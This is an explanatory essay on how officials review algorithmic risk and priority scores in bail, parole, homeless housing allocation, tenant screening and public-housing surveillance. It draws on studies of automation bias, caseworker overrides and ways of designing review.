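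Reviewers have more time when they decide on supervision after prison than when they decide on bail or respond to an emergency report. In England and Wales, the prison and probation services use a tool called OASys to estimate the risk of reoffending and of serious harm. It uses both fixed facts and facts that can change, according to *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022). An officer who sees someone every two weeks can notice that he has found a job or started drinking again, and adjust the level of supervision. The officer can also correct a wrong decision a month later, but a bail decision corrected that late is little help to someone who has already lost a home while in jail awaiting trial.

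Outcomes are also easier to see, because everyone under supervision is in the community. But the level of supervision affects what officers see, so outcomes are biased evidence of whether the officer or the score was right. If an officer overrides a low score and makes someone report every week, that person has more chances to miss an appointment or fail a drug test. The officer may then find a violation that nobody would have noticed under lighter supervision, and conclude that the override was correct.

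The decision to grant parole is closer to bail because it also has the problem of selective labels. Pennsylvania's parole board has used a more advanced machine learning tool, the only one in use that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find. It may predict somewhat better, but its more complicated formula makes it harder for a board member to see which fact is wrong or missing.

### Why let officials depart from the score at all?

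Despite these results, the best reason for judges not to simply follow the tool is that a score can only be as good as the file it is based on. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how often the file is inadequate. The study covers 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County between 2020 and 2025, after the reform. In each case, the magistrate had to decide whether to release the person without requiring money up front.

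The researchers looked for simple formulas that would reproduce each magistrate's decisions from the court's data, and found good ones for most magistrates. But about 18 percent of the decisions did not fit any of the good formulas for the magistrate who made them. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of these decisions and found an explanation there for each one.

Some were errors in the data. On one form, somebody had ticked the boxes for two kinds of bond that a defendant can't receive together, and the database recorded the wrong one. In other cases the magistrate knew about events outside the county. One defendant had missed court, which would normally count against him, but he said he had been in custody elsewhere at the time. The data also had no place for some details. Two men faced the same class of family assault charge, so a tool that used only the charge would treat them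 alike, but one had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, while the other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child.

These cases support discretion, but less strongly than they appear to. The researchers relied on the reasons magistrates wrote down, which are not always their real reasons. They also had no data on what the defendants did afterwards, so they couldn't test whether the unusual decisions were better. And a county could fix some of the problems at the source, for instance by getting records from neighboring counties, which would help in every case, not only when a magistrate notices the problem.

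A score describes how a group of people with similar records behaved, but a defendant can fairly ask for a decision about himself, from someone who will hear that he was in another jail that day and can act on it. Manchanda and colleagues, who are generally sympathetic to algorithms, say humans are always needed for this kind of recourse. Judges also have a stake in it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) notes that scores that misrepresent risk can undermine the legitimacy of the officials who rely on them.

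But individual attention is fair only if the result doesn't depend on which magistrate hears the case. When the researchers matched similar cases in Harris County, the same magistrate reached the same result 76 percent of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time, little better than chance. The formulas for one pair of magistrates gave opposite answers in 94 percent of cases with defendants aged 24 or under. A young man arrested in Houston may benefit from a magistrate who listens to his explanation, but his release can depend just as much on which magistrate is on duty.

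## Deciding who gets housing with a priority or screening score

A magistrate can release one defendant without having to jail another, but housing workers have to share out a fixed number of homes.

Since 2012, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has required the communities it funds to use coordinated entry, according to the USC Center for AI in Society's *CESTTRR Final Report 2023* (2023). Under this system, a community assesses all homeless people in a standard way and offers its scarce places to the most vulnerable first.

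### From the first call to an offer

*Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) describes a fairly typical process in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. A person calls a county office or meets an outreach worker. A staff member checks that the person is homeless and runs an assessment that produces a score from 1 to 10. The staff member then checks which programs the person qualifies for, which can depend on disability, military service or how long they have been homeless. A coordinator puts them on the right waiting lists. When a housing provider has an opening, it asks the county for a name. In many communities, staff from several organizations first meet to discuss the people near the top of the list, in what is called a case conference. The provider then makes an offer, which the person can turn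 down.

Workers can affect who gets housing without changing the score. Allegheny takes people off the list if staff can't reach them for 45 days, unless they are enrolled in a shelter or outreach program. A worker who goes out to find someone whose phone is dead may therefore help that person more than overriding the score would.

In a 2017 notice, HUD accepts that an assessment can miss things, for instance because people withhold information. It lets caseworkers add what they know at a case conference or in some other way, but only if the information is relevant to the priorities in the community's written policy. If the policy treats serious illness as a priority, for example, a caseworker can report that a man has stopped taking his insulin, but she can't move him up the list because he has been patient and pleasant.

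### The questionnaire most communities used

The best-known assessment is the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), a questionnaire with a points system and no machine learning. More than a thousand North American communities have used it, according to *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025).

The score depends heavily on the interviewer. One question asks whether the person has exchanged sex for money, run drugs for someone or had unprotected sex with a stranger. People may well say no to someone they met ten minutes ago, and each untruthful no can lower their score by a point. In a hypothetical example, two women have identical histories. The first talks to an outreach worker she has known for months and scores 11, while the second talks to a stranger at a desk and scores 7. Anyone who later reviews the scores will think the first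 woman is in more danger.

Communities have tried to manage this through training. A Denver-area course, *How to Administer an Assessment for the Coordinated Entry Process*, tells staff that they can't change the questions, which belong to the company that wrote them, but can change how they deliver them. Homebase's *Napa VI-SPDAT Single Adult Facilitation Guide* (2025) gives interviewers a sample script. The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023) quotes an instruction given to staff in Los Angeles: "DO NOT VOLUNTEER THE SCORE OR THE SCORING PROCESS." Secrecy may make it harder to coach people on their answers, but it also leaves someone who scored low because of a misunderstanding with no reason to correct it.

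Researchers also found that scores differed by race. The *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data* (2019) found that race helped predict who got a high score. In Allegheny, white clients averaged 8.4 and Black clients 7.5 on a scale of 1 to 16. Cheng and colleagues found that Black and white clients with the same score were equally likely to get into a housing program. Overall, however, 17.6 percent of white clients got in, compared with 14.5 percent of Black clients, at least partly because their scores differed.

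The county's own analysis in 2018 found that the tool's scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services.

In December 2020, OrgCode, the company behind the questionnaire, announced that it would phase the questionnaire out. It was concerned partly that communities were deciding who got help by the score alone, when the score was meant to be only one part of the decision, according to the National Alliance to End Homelessness (2022). OrgCode also cited racial and gender equity. But so many communities had built their systems around the questionnaire that ending it too quickly might bring everything to a halt, OrgCode warned in *The Time Seems Right*. King County, which includes Seattle, dropped the questionnaire in March 2022 and now uses a two-question triage tool, according to KCRHA's *Assessment*. Napa County, California, was still training interviewers to use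 the questionnaire in April 2025.

In Canada, too, nobody had released a replacement that covered single adults, families and young people when OrgCode said its support would end in 2022, according to *Triage and Assessment Tools*, a page by the Canadian Alliance to End Homelessness. The city of London, Ontario, had meanwhile built a model that uses shelter records to predict who will become chronically homeless.

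### Predicting harm from government records

Allegheny replaced the questionnaire in August 2020 with the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), which requires almost no information from the client. It uses the county's records of jail stays, court cases, health care, child welfare and earlier homelessness, but does not use race. Three machine learning models each estimate the chance of a different event in the next 12 months: a jail stay, a hospital stay for mental health or addiction paid for by Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), or at least four emergency room visits paid for by Medicaid. The tool combines the three results into a score from 1 to 10.

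This removes the interviewer's influence and spares people the intrusive questions. It also means that people the county has no records on will tend to look low-risk. The county therefore kept a short questionnaire, the Alt-AHA. Workers must use it for people who are new to the county's data, have recently moved to the county, have not lived there consistently or are fleeing domestic violence. They sometimes use it in other cases and must record why. The higher of the two scores counts, so the questionnaire can raise a person's priority but never lower it, much as Spanish police officers can raise but not lower risk ratings for domestic violence.

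Cheng and colleagues examined 6,542 assessments of single adults from January 2018 to March 2022. Decisions about who got into a program followed the old questionnaire before the change and the new score afterward. Black clients' average on the new score was slightly higher than white clients' (7.1 versus 6.6), but the gap in who got help did not close. After the change, 23.3 percent of white clients got into a program, compared with 19.5 percent of Black clients.

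Much of the remaining gap was among people assessed through the exception, the Alt-AHA. Workers used it for 24.5 percent of white clients but only 11.8 percent of Black clients. Among those assessed this way, 30 percent of white clients and 15.4 percent of Black clients got into a program. For everyone else, the rates calculated from the study's figures were nearly equal, at about 21 and 20 percent.

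This doesn't show that workers favored white clients. The county had less data on white clients, so the rules called for the exception more often for them, and the most common reasons workers gave for using it were poor data and clients not having lived in the county consistently. White clients were also more likely to be chronically homeless or disabled, which makes people eligible for more programs. Only 399 people went through the exception, too few to separate these explanations. The pandemic also changed the county's housing policy during the study. Rhema Vaithianathan, who co-wrote the study, led the development of the AHA, as the paper discloses, though the study's main result is not favorable to the tool.

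Still, an agency that checked only the automatic score for bias would have found very little and missed where the gap was. An exception meant to help people with sparse records favors whichever group has sparser records, and it moves everyone else on the list down slightly.

### What workers and homeless people think of the score

For *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people about an unnamed county's tool, which closely matches Allegheny's. Four were county workers, five worked for nonprofit service providers and twelve were or had been homeless. The researchers used comic strips to explain each of the tool's design choices, because some participants had trouble reading and few knew anything about machine learning.

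Some of their objections were that records of health care use can misrepresent a person's need. Someone might go to the emergency room to get out of the cold. Another person might go every week for two years, then stop and move into a tent. The tool would count fewer visits, but one county worker thought this person's health was probably worse than before. "The lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need," the worker said. A formerly homeless man described leaving a hospital in pain after staff searched him for the third time. His records would show little use of health care for a reason unrelated to his health.

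Some participants thought the tool measured the wrong thing even when its predictions were right. A frightened 25-year-old in her first week on the street might get a very low score. Jail stays and hospital admissions are expensive for the county, and one service provider suspected that the tool measured costs to powerful institutions more than harm to people.

Workers who thought a score was too low could officially use the alternative questionnaire or file a special request. But one worker said of using the questionnaire, "we're really not supposed to do that." Her supervisor had passed on the developers' advice not to ask "what's in the sausage." The worker described a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored only three, and said she had to work very hard to get him any help. These workers often had the relevant information but lacked the time to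 act on it and had limited authority.

The interviews show that people without technical training can find faults in a tool that its accuracy figures would not reveal. But with only 21 participants, most recruited through the county or service providers, the interviews can't establish how common these problems are. The participants also disagreed, for instance about whether the tool should consider race. The questionnaire was not a perfect remedy either, as one man explained that he had got in by being "a really good test taker."

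### Moving one person up moves another down

Suppose four people with scores of 9, 8, 7 and 3 are waiting for two homes. A caseworker knows that the man who scored 3 is seriously ill and gets him moved to the top. He and the person who scored 9 now get the homes, and the woman who scored 8 no longer gets one.

The override was right only if the man needed the home more than the woman who would otherwise have received it. The caseworker knows a great deal about him but perhaps only her score. Showing that his score was too low isn't enough, because hers may have been too low as well. This is a good reason to hold case conferences, where someone who knows the woman may be present.

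If every worker added two points to their own clients' scores, the four people would score 11, 10, 9 and 5, and the same two would get the homes. If only one worker did it, her clients would move ahead of people whose workers had followed the rules. An agency that relies on advocacy will therefore tend to house people with persistent caseworkers ahead of people who have no caseworker.

Caseworkers can nonetheless use their discretion well. In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) studied 12,546 households that sought help in St. Louis between 2007 and 2014, before the city ranked people by score. They looked for simple rules, with at most four yes-or-no steps, that would reproduce most of the caseworkers' decisions. About a quarter of the decisions did not fit the rules, and they treated these as discretionary.

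The study focused on emergency shelters, which offer a bed for the night, and transitional housing, which offers a longer stay with more support but is in shorter supply. Caseworkers gave 688 households transitional housing when the rules pointed to a shelter, and gave 749 a shelter place when the rules pointed to transitional housing. Both groups were less vulnerable than the average household the rules had sorted the same way. The households moved into transitional housing stood to gain more from it than a random group would have, while those moved to shelters gave up about as much as a random group would have. On these estimates, the caseworkers' changes made good use of the scarce transitional housing.

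The estimates, though, come from a model's predictions of who would return to homelessness, and nobody could observe what would have happened to the same household in the other program. A decision that did not fit the rules may also have had a practical reason, such as a full building. And the caseworkers were choosing the households that would benefit most, but federal policy later told communities not to put those households first. A very vulnerable person may benefit less from a place than someone with milder problems but still have the stronger claim to it.

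A prediction can also influence which of these aims a reviewer pursues. In an earlier experiment that Pokharel and colleagues describe, 458 online volunteers chose which of two households should get transitional housing. Seeing predictions of who would become homeless again nudged undecided volunteers toward the households most likely to succeed. An agency that shows staff such predictions only to inform them may change its policy without noticing.

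### Overrides as a limited budget

A caseworker can't override the recommendation every time, because places are scarce and managers ask questions. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) treats overrides as a budget that a caseworker has to spread over time. In an invented example, a caseworker has one override left and two weeks to use it. There is a 50 percent chance that an override will help in a case next week, and the average benefit in such a case is 10 points. Saving the override is therefore worth 5 points, so she should use it this week only if the benefit is at least 5 points.

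The paper proves that making every benefit ten times larger would not change how often she uses overrides, because the value of waiting would also be ten times larger. How often she uses them depends more on whether the benefits are similar or a few are enormous. If an override occasionally saves someone's life, she should wait for that case.

In the St. Louis records, caseworkers moved more households into a type of housing when people had recently left it. Overrides were also most common on Mondays and early in the budget year. This pattern is consistent with people spending a budget too early, but staffing and intake schedules could also produce it. Either way, a household's chance of an exception seems to depend partly on when it asks. An agency that sees more overrides in July than in May shouldn't assume that the score has become less accurate.

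### Asking a language model to rank the same people

Overworked staff may be tempted to ask a language model who should get housing first. Pokharel and colleagues tested this by giving two small models the questionnaire answers of real St. Louis households. For each pair of households, the model chose which was more vulnerable, and the researchers combined these choices into a full ranking. They then repeated the process.

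The same model gave very different rankings when run a second time. Agreement between the two runs ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The rankings also had little in common with the VI-SPDAT's. For single adults, the model's rankings predicted who got intensive help less well than the VI-SPDAT did. For families and young people, nothing predicted it well.

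The models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, were far weaker than today's best models, so the results are little evidence of what today's best could do. The researchers used them because they could not let confidential records leave their own computers. Agencies with the same restriction may also use small models.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, suggests how to check a model before using it by measuring two kinds of consistency. A model's judgments can conflict within one run, as when it puts Ann ahead of Bob, Bob ahead of Carl and Carl ahead of Ann, and its final order can change between runs. Of three models tested, Llama was the most consistent within a run and Qwen was the most consistent between runs.

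An agency needs to check both measures, because a program that put the names in random order and then kept that order would produce rankings that never contradict each other. A caseworker who sees only one list can't tell that the order is random. Neither measure would detect a model that is biased in the same way every time.

### How scarcity widens the gaps between groups

Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, show that a ranking can produce gaps between groups even if everyone applies it perfectly. They used data on who was in the shelters of a large North American city in October 2024 to calculate what would happen if families came before single adults. This rule does not use refugee status, but it benefits refugee claimants because they are more likely to be in the shelters with their families.

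If there are homes for only 5 percent of people, 5.5 percent of refugee claimants and 4.4 percent of everyone else get one. An official may consider this gap of about one percentage point trivial, but a single man who is not a refugee may look at the same gap and see that refugees have a 26 percent better chance than people like him.

The relative gap between groups tends to be largest when homes are scarcest, and it would disappear if there were enough homes for everyone. In another of the paper's examples, 40 percent of one group and 1 percent of another get help. If slightly more funding raises both figures by one point, the difference is still 39 points, but the first group goes from being 40 times as likely to get help to about 20 times as likely.

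Even a reviewer who treats every applicant fairly can't remove this kind of gap, because it comes from the decision to put families first. The agency could narrow it by reserving some homes for each category. Giving families 70 percent and single adults 30 percent would cut the refugees' advantage in the shelter example from 26 percent to 13, but some families would then wait while single adults got homes. Moon and Guha chose those shares arbitrarily and don't argue against priorities as such. They argue that a more efficient ranking can't make up for a lack of homes, and that a cut in supply can make the same ranking feel much more unfair to the people it leaves out.

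### When a screening score blocks a voucher

Someone who reaches the top of a list may get a voucher, a government subsidy that pays part of the rent to a private landlord. They still have to find a landlord who will accept them, and many landlords buy a screening score that predicts whether an applicant will be a good tenant.

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a housing voucher, applied for an apartment in 2021. The management company rejected her because of her SafeRent screening score. She sent references showing that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years, but the management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. No one in the process had both the information and the authority to change the decision.

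Louis and other applicants sued, arguing that the score included credit history and debts unrelated to rent but not the voucher, which typically covers most of the rent. They said this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but settled for about $2.3 million, and a judge approved the deal in November 2024. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score for voucher holders unless independent experts have validated it.

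The settlement therefore removes the score instead of adding a reviewer. Landlords still get the applicant's records but have to judge them themselves. This at least lets them consider 16 years of paid rent, though a landlord who cares only about credit history can still reject the same people.

In 2024, HUD told landlords that they were still responsible for discrimination when they relied on a screening company, and that they should let applicants dispute the results. HUD withdrew that guidance in 2025, although the Fair Housing Act still applies to tenant screening. The White House rules on "high-impact" AI apply to federal agencies, but not to private landlords or the local organizations that run coordinated entry.

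### Cameras in public housing

People who get a home in public housing may come under surveillance there. In 2023, the Washington Post reported that the housing authority in Scott County, Virginia, used cameras with facial recognition to look for people it had banned from its property. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the housing authority used software to search recordings for movement near the doors of tenants it suspected of breaking overnight guest rules.

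A housing manager who gets such an alert should first check whether it identified the right person, then whether the ban is still valid and whether the tenant knew about the visit. The manager should consider whether the tenant deserves a warning, or anything more, only after these checks. Software can help only with identifying the person. A tenant who loses the home may go back to the bottom of a waiting list that took years to get through.

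False matches are also more likely to fall repeatedly on the same person in a residential building than on a street. Suppose 300 residents each pass a camera four times a day and the system raises one false alert for every 10,000 faces. That is about one false alert every eight days, but the alerts will not be spread evenly among the residents. Someone who looks like a banned person may set off the camera repeatedly. A manager who sees the same face flagged five times may treat the alerts as five separate pieces of evidence, even though they all come from the same resemblance.

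In April 2023, HUD barred housing authorities from spending one type of emergency security grant on facial recognition, but they can still use other money for it. In 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, recommended that HUD give them more specific written guidance, for example on what they may use facial recognition for, when they need residents' consent and how to handle errors.

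## Setting up the reviewer's job so that errors can be caught

The bail judges who did worse than their tool typically heard each case in less than five minutes, and some housing workers who noticed a bad score had no time to dispute it. Agencies set most of a reviewer's working conditions before the reviewer starts. They choose what the reviewer sees and when, how long each case may take, how much training the reviewer gets beforehand, how hard it is to disagree with the tool, who is blamed for mistakes, and whether anyone checks the reviewer's work.

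### Why people follow a wrong output

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistakes. A reviewer makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong output, such as a false alert, and an error of omission by failing to act on a real problem because the system did not flag it.

Expertise does not remove the bias. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong.

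Other experiments have looked for automation bias and not found it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran a series of them in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some got the prediction from an algorithm and others from a human expert. Those given the algorithm's prediction were no more likely to follow it than those given the expert's. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a guide to AI in public benefits, uses Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's definition of automation bias.

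This result suggests only that people give no more weight to advice from a computer than to advice from a person. They may still give too much weight to both, as in John Howard's face-matching experiment.

The second Dutch experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background to test for selective adherence. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. A manager would have trouble spotting this bias in daily work, because a reviewer who has it still overrides the system, sometimes often, and so looks independent.

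The third experiment used civil servants, who showed no automation bias either, and this time no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were unusually alert to discrimination, because the experiment came soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits. That may be right, but the participants and the timing both changed between the second and third experiments, so it's hard to know which mattered. If the scandal was the reason, the effect may fade as people forget it.

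*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which took place in a real admissions office at a selective US university. Officers reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from 1 to 10 for the predicted chance of admission. The researchers had built two models that were about equally accurate but gave different scores to more than 70 percent of applicants, and they chose at random which model's score an officer saw. Showing officers the higher score did not noticeably improve an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores were far apart.

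So officials don't automatically defer to a score. These officers had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university used no cutoff score. The experiment measured only whether the score changed decisions, so an officer who never looked at it would have passed the test while missing any useful information it contained. But Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people monitoring automated recommendations were less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate.

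### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer who sees only the output has nothing to check it against. The best evidence on this comes from an accident in Allegheny County, the Pennsylvania county that later built the housing score.

Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect need investigation. In August 2016, the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records, for the risk that a child would be removed from home or be the subject of another report. If the removal score was 18 or higher, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

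The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong data into the model, often zeros in place of the recorded values. A family with three earlier reports, for example, might have counted as having none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to show how staff reacted to errors.

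Staff investigated 66 percent of all cases with a mandatory label, but only 57 percent of those that had the label because of the fault. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have had a higher score and around 30 percent of the others. After these investigations, the county opened a case for more than half of the families with understated scores, compared with 15 percent of the rest. Staff had therefore found families who needed attention, and had not merely guessed the correct scores.

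Staff were much worse at catching overstated scores. Outside the highest band, they investigated families with overstated scores about as often as families with correct ones. They also investigated most of the families wrongly given the mandatory label. A "wrong" score here means only that the tool miscalculated, so what the caller said may still have justified some of those investigations.

De-Arteaga and colleagues name several conditions that probably helped staff catch errors. Staff heard the report itself and could open the county's records, which were correct even when the score was not. They had learned to read those records before the score existed, and they had time to check them and freedom to disagree with the score. The researchers inferred these conditions from the data and from conversations with county staff, and could not test each one separately. Their point about experience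 is the most worrying for the future, because someone hired after 2016 has never done the job without a score.

The hotline's score came without an explanation. An explanation might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have reassured staff enough that they stopped opening the records. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of software. When the software recommended the wrong treatment and gave a simple reason, the clinicians chose the right treatment less often. Spatola points to research in which explanations reduced overreliance mainly when checking them was easier than doing the whole task. A housing score that linked each point to the hospital or jail record behind it would probably meet that condition, while a page of statistical weights probably wouldn't.

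### Judging before seeing the output

Reviewers find it hard to judge a file independently once they have seen a score. For tasks that are not urgent, the EDPS suggests that reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the system's output, as some radiologists already do. A housing worker, for example, would read the application, enter a provisional priority, see the score, and then confirm or change the priority with a short reason.

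This also creates a useful record. If a worker first rates a man as urgent and then moves him to the bottom of the list after seeing a score of 3, a manager can ask what the worker learned from the score that wasn't in the file. If only the final decision were recorded, the worker would appear to have simply agreed with the score.

The method doesn't suit live alerts, where the alert is the reason anyone is looking. It also takes more time, and its value depends on how good the reviewer's own judgment is.

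### When a person adds something

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they measured differences in standard deviations (the typical spread in performance). On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

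The average hides a large split. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photos | 73% | 81% | 90% |

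The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so the difference came from the people. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject, so many of their corrections introduce new mistakes.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a follow-up covering experiments with generative AI, which produces text and images. It used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers and found the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35, though only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI working alone. The researchers checked samples of the agents' work themselves, but they call those checks small.

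The two analyses differ on whether explanations help. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it provided explanations. Both analyses compare different experiments, so something else about the experiments with explanations could be responsible.

The gap of 0.23 or 0.35 is a warning for public agencies, but it doesn't settle whether to have a reviewer. The experiments scored people on measures such as accuracy, which leave out a defendant's right to a hearing, and in some fields the law requires a person anyway. The results are more useful for deciding what the reviewer should do. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after input from the AI, and in most of the decision tasks both had judged the whole question.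 Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job in advance, and their average result was positive but far too uncertain to rely on. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, though this doesn't prove that the division caused them. In a face search, for example, the software could rank the photos while the detective looks for independent evidence.

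### Time and training

Reviewers who are short of time tend to accept the output, because that usually takes one click, whereas they have to justify rejecting it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported. Staff were supposed to check the resulting debt notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, influenced by targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

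The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. The EDPS notes that confirming that a photo shows someone driving takes less time than deciding whether it shows an offense. An agency that sets one time limit for every kind of case will probably base it on the easy ones.

A system that is usually right can also make the people checking it less alert. In Spatola's experiments, people who got direct answers from an AI relied on it more over time, and when it later gave them wrong guidance, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors. An agency that judges its reviewers after a smooth first month may therefore be seeing them at their best. It can help them stay alert by mixing test cases with known answers into their work, as airport security does with fake images of weapons.

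A reviewer who looks carefully can still miss errors if they don't know what a mistake looks like, and training is meant to prevent this. The EDPS says police and judges in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of severe partner violence. It recommends showing reviewers real examples of the system's failures, since research has found that this reduces automation bias.

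Training that shows reviewers a tool's mistakes risks making them trust it too little. De-Arteaga and colleagues review research on "algorithm aversion," in which people who have seen a tool make mistakes stop using it even though it is more accurate than they are. To guard against this, a trainer could show hotline staff a case in which the score missed an earlier report of abuse, and then several in which a surprising score turned out to be right. It is not yet known whether such a course would work. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban concede that nobody yet knows what the training should look like, and advise agencies to monitor whatever training they choose.

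### Authority and blame

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that got different levels of help. Advisers were officially allowed to change the result, but the EDPS says they had too many clients and little guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Advisers in those offices may therefore have left errors uncorrected even when they spotted them.

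Small obstacles also affect reviewers' decisions. Allegheny's hotline staff, for example, needed a supervisor's approval to close a case with a mandatory label. That requirement is reasonable if the county thinks missing an abused child is worse than making an unnecessary visit. But requiring extra approval for one choice pushes reviewers toward the other, so an agency should require it only where it wants that effect.

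Authority also does little good if reviewers use it for the wrong purpose. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research center with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

Reviewers who are allowed to override a recommendation can still be afraid to. A recommendation seems to protect bail judges from blame, and a judge who overrides it gives up that protection. An agency makes this fear worse if it investigates only the overrides that went badly, because its reviewers will soon learn that agreeing is safe. It needs to investigate wrong outputs that reviewers approved just as thoroughly.

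The EDPS warns against scapegoating the reviewer, which can hide underlying problems just as blaming "pilot error" can hide bad training or a badly designed cockpit. It recommends asking why the system let the mistake through. Reviewers should still bear some personal responsibility, because people who felt accountable to others showed less automation bias in research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues. A sensible compromise is probably to hold reviewers responsible for examining the evidence, and managers for giving them the time and information to do so.

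### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch the mistakes of a tired or biased colleague. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which the second person sees the first one's decision and confirms or challenges it, from parallel review, in which both people judge the case without knowing what the other decided.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system produces 100 wrong outputs and that each reviewer working alone would catch 80. If the second reviewer can't see the first reviewer's decisions and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 wrong outputs get past both. If the second reviewer sees that a colleague has approved the remaining 20, and catches just 5 of them, 15 get through. Two people often find the same cases difficult, so 4 is a best case. Still, a colleague's opinion can sway a reviewer as much as a computer's output can, which is a good reason to hide that opinion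 at first.

Blind review needs a rule for disagreements. If each of two reviewers wrongly rejects 10 of every 100 correct outputs, and either can block a case, together they will block 19 of the 100. Sending disagreements to a third person avoids this but takes more staff time.

Sequential review takes less work than blind review if the second reviewer can start from the first one's notes, and it lets them test the reasoning as well as the result. The EDPS considers it well suited to decisions that allow time for reflection, but gives no trial results comparing it with blind review. An agency could combine the two by having both reviewers decide separately and then discuss the cases on which they differ. Whichever method is used, someone has to make sure the second check takes place, which it often didn't in the New York police intelligence unit.

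### Sending uncertain cases to a person, or flagging them

Reviewing every case with equal care is expensive, so an agency may want to concentrate on those where the system's predictions are uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. In "selective abstention," the system hides its uncertain predictions and the official decides without them. In "selective friction," the official sees every prediction, but the uncertain ones carry a yellow warning flag meant to slow the official down.

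Both methods need a measure of uncertainty. The paper uses entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction with probability *p* is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

The entropy of a prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, is 1 when the system gives a 50 percent chance of reoffending, about 0.47 at 90 percent, and 0 at either 0 or 100 percent. If the agency sets the threshold at 0.88, it treats every prediction between roughly 30 and 70 percent as uncertain.

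But people from under-represented groups tend to fall into that range more often, because a model usually has less data on them and its predictions about them are less certain. Under abstention, they would more often get a decision from an unaided official, which may take longer and depend more on who the official is. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful indirect discrimination in Britain, where a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage is illegal unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. They think flags are easier to defend, because everyone goes through the same process and the official loses no information.

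That is a legal argument built on hypothetical cases, and the paper leaves open whether flags lead to better decisions. In its most troubling scenario, the system predicts that a defendant is at low risk but flags the prediction as uncertain, and the judge treats the flag as a reason for a harsher sentence. If judges did this more often to minority defendants, the flag would harm the people it was supposed to protect.

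Hiding the prediction makes the official form an opinion without being swayed by it. This is useful when the official knows things the system doesn't, as the hotline staff did. The bail judges' record suggests that it could lead to worse decisions elsewhere. Flags become less effective if they appear on every third case.

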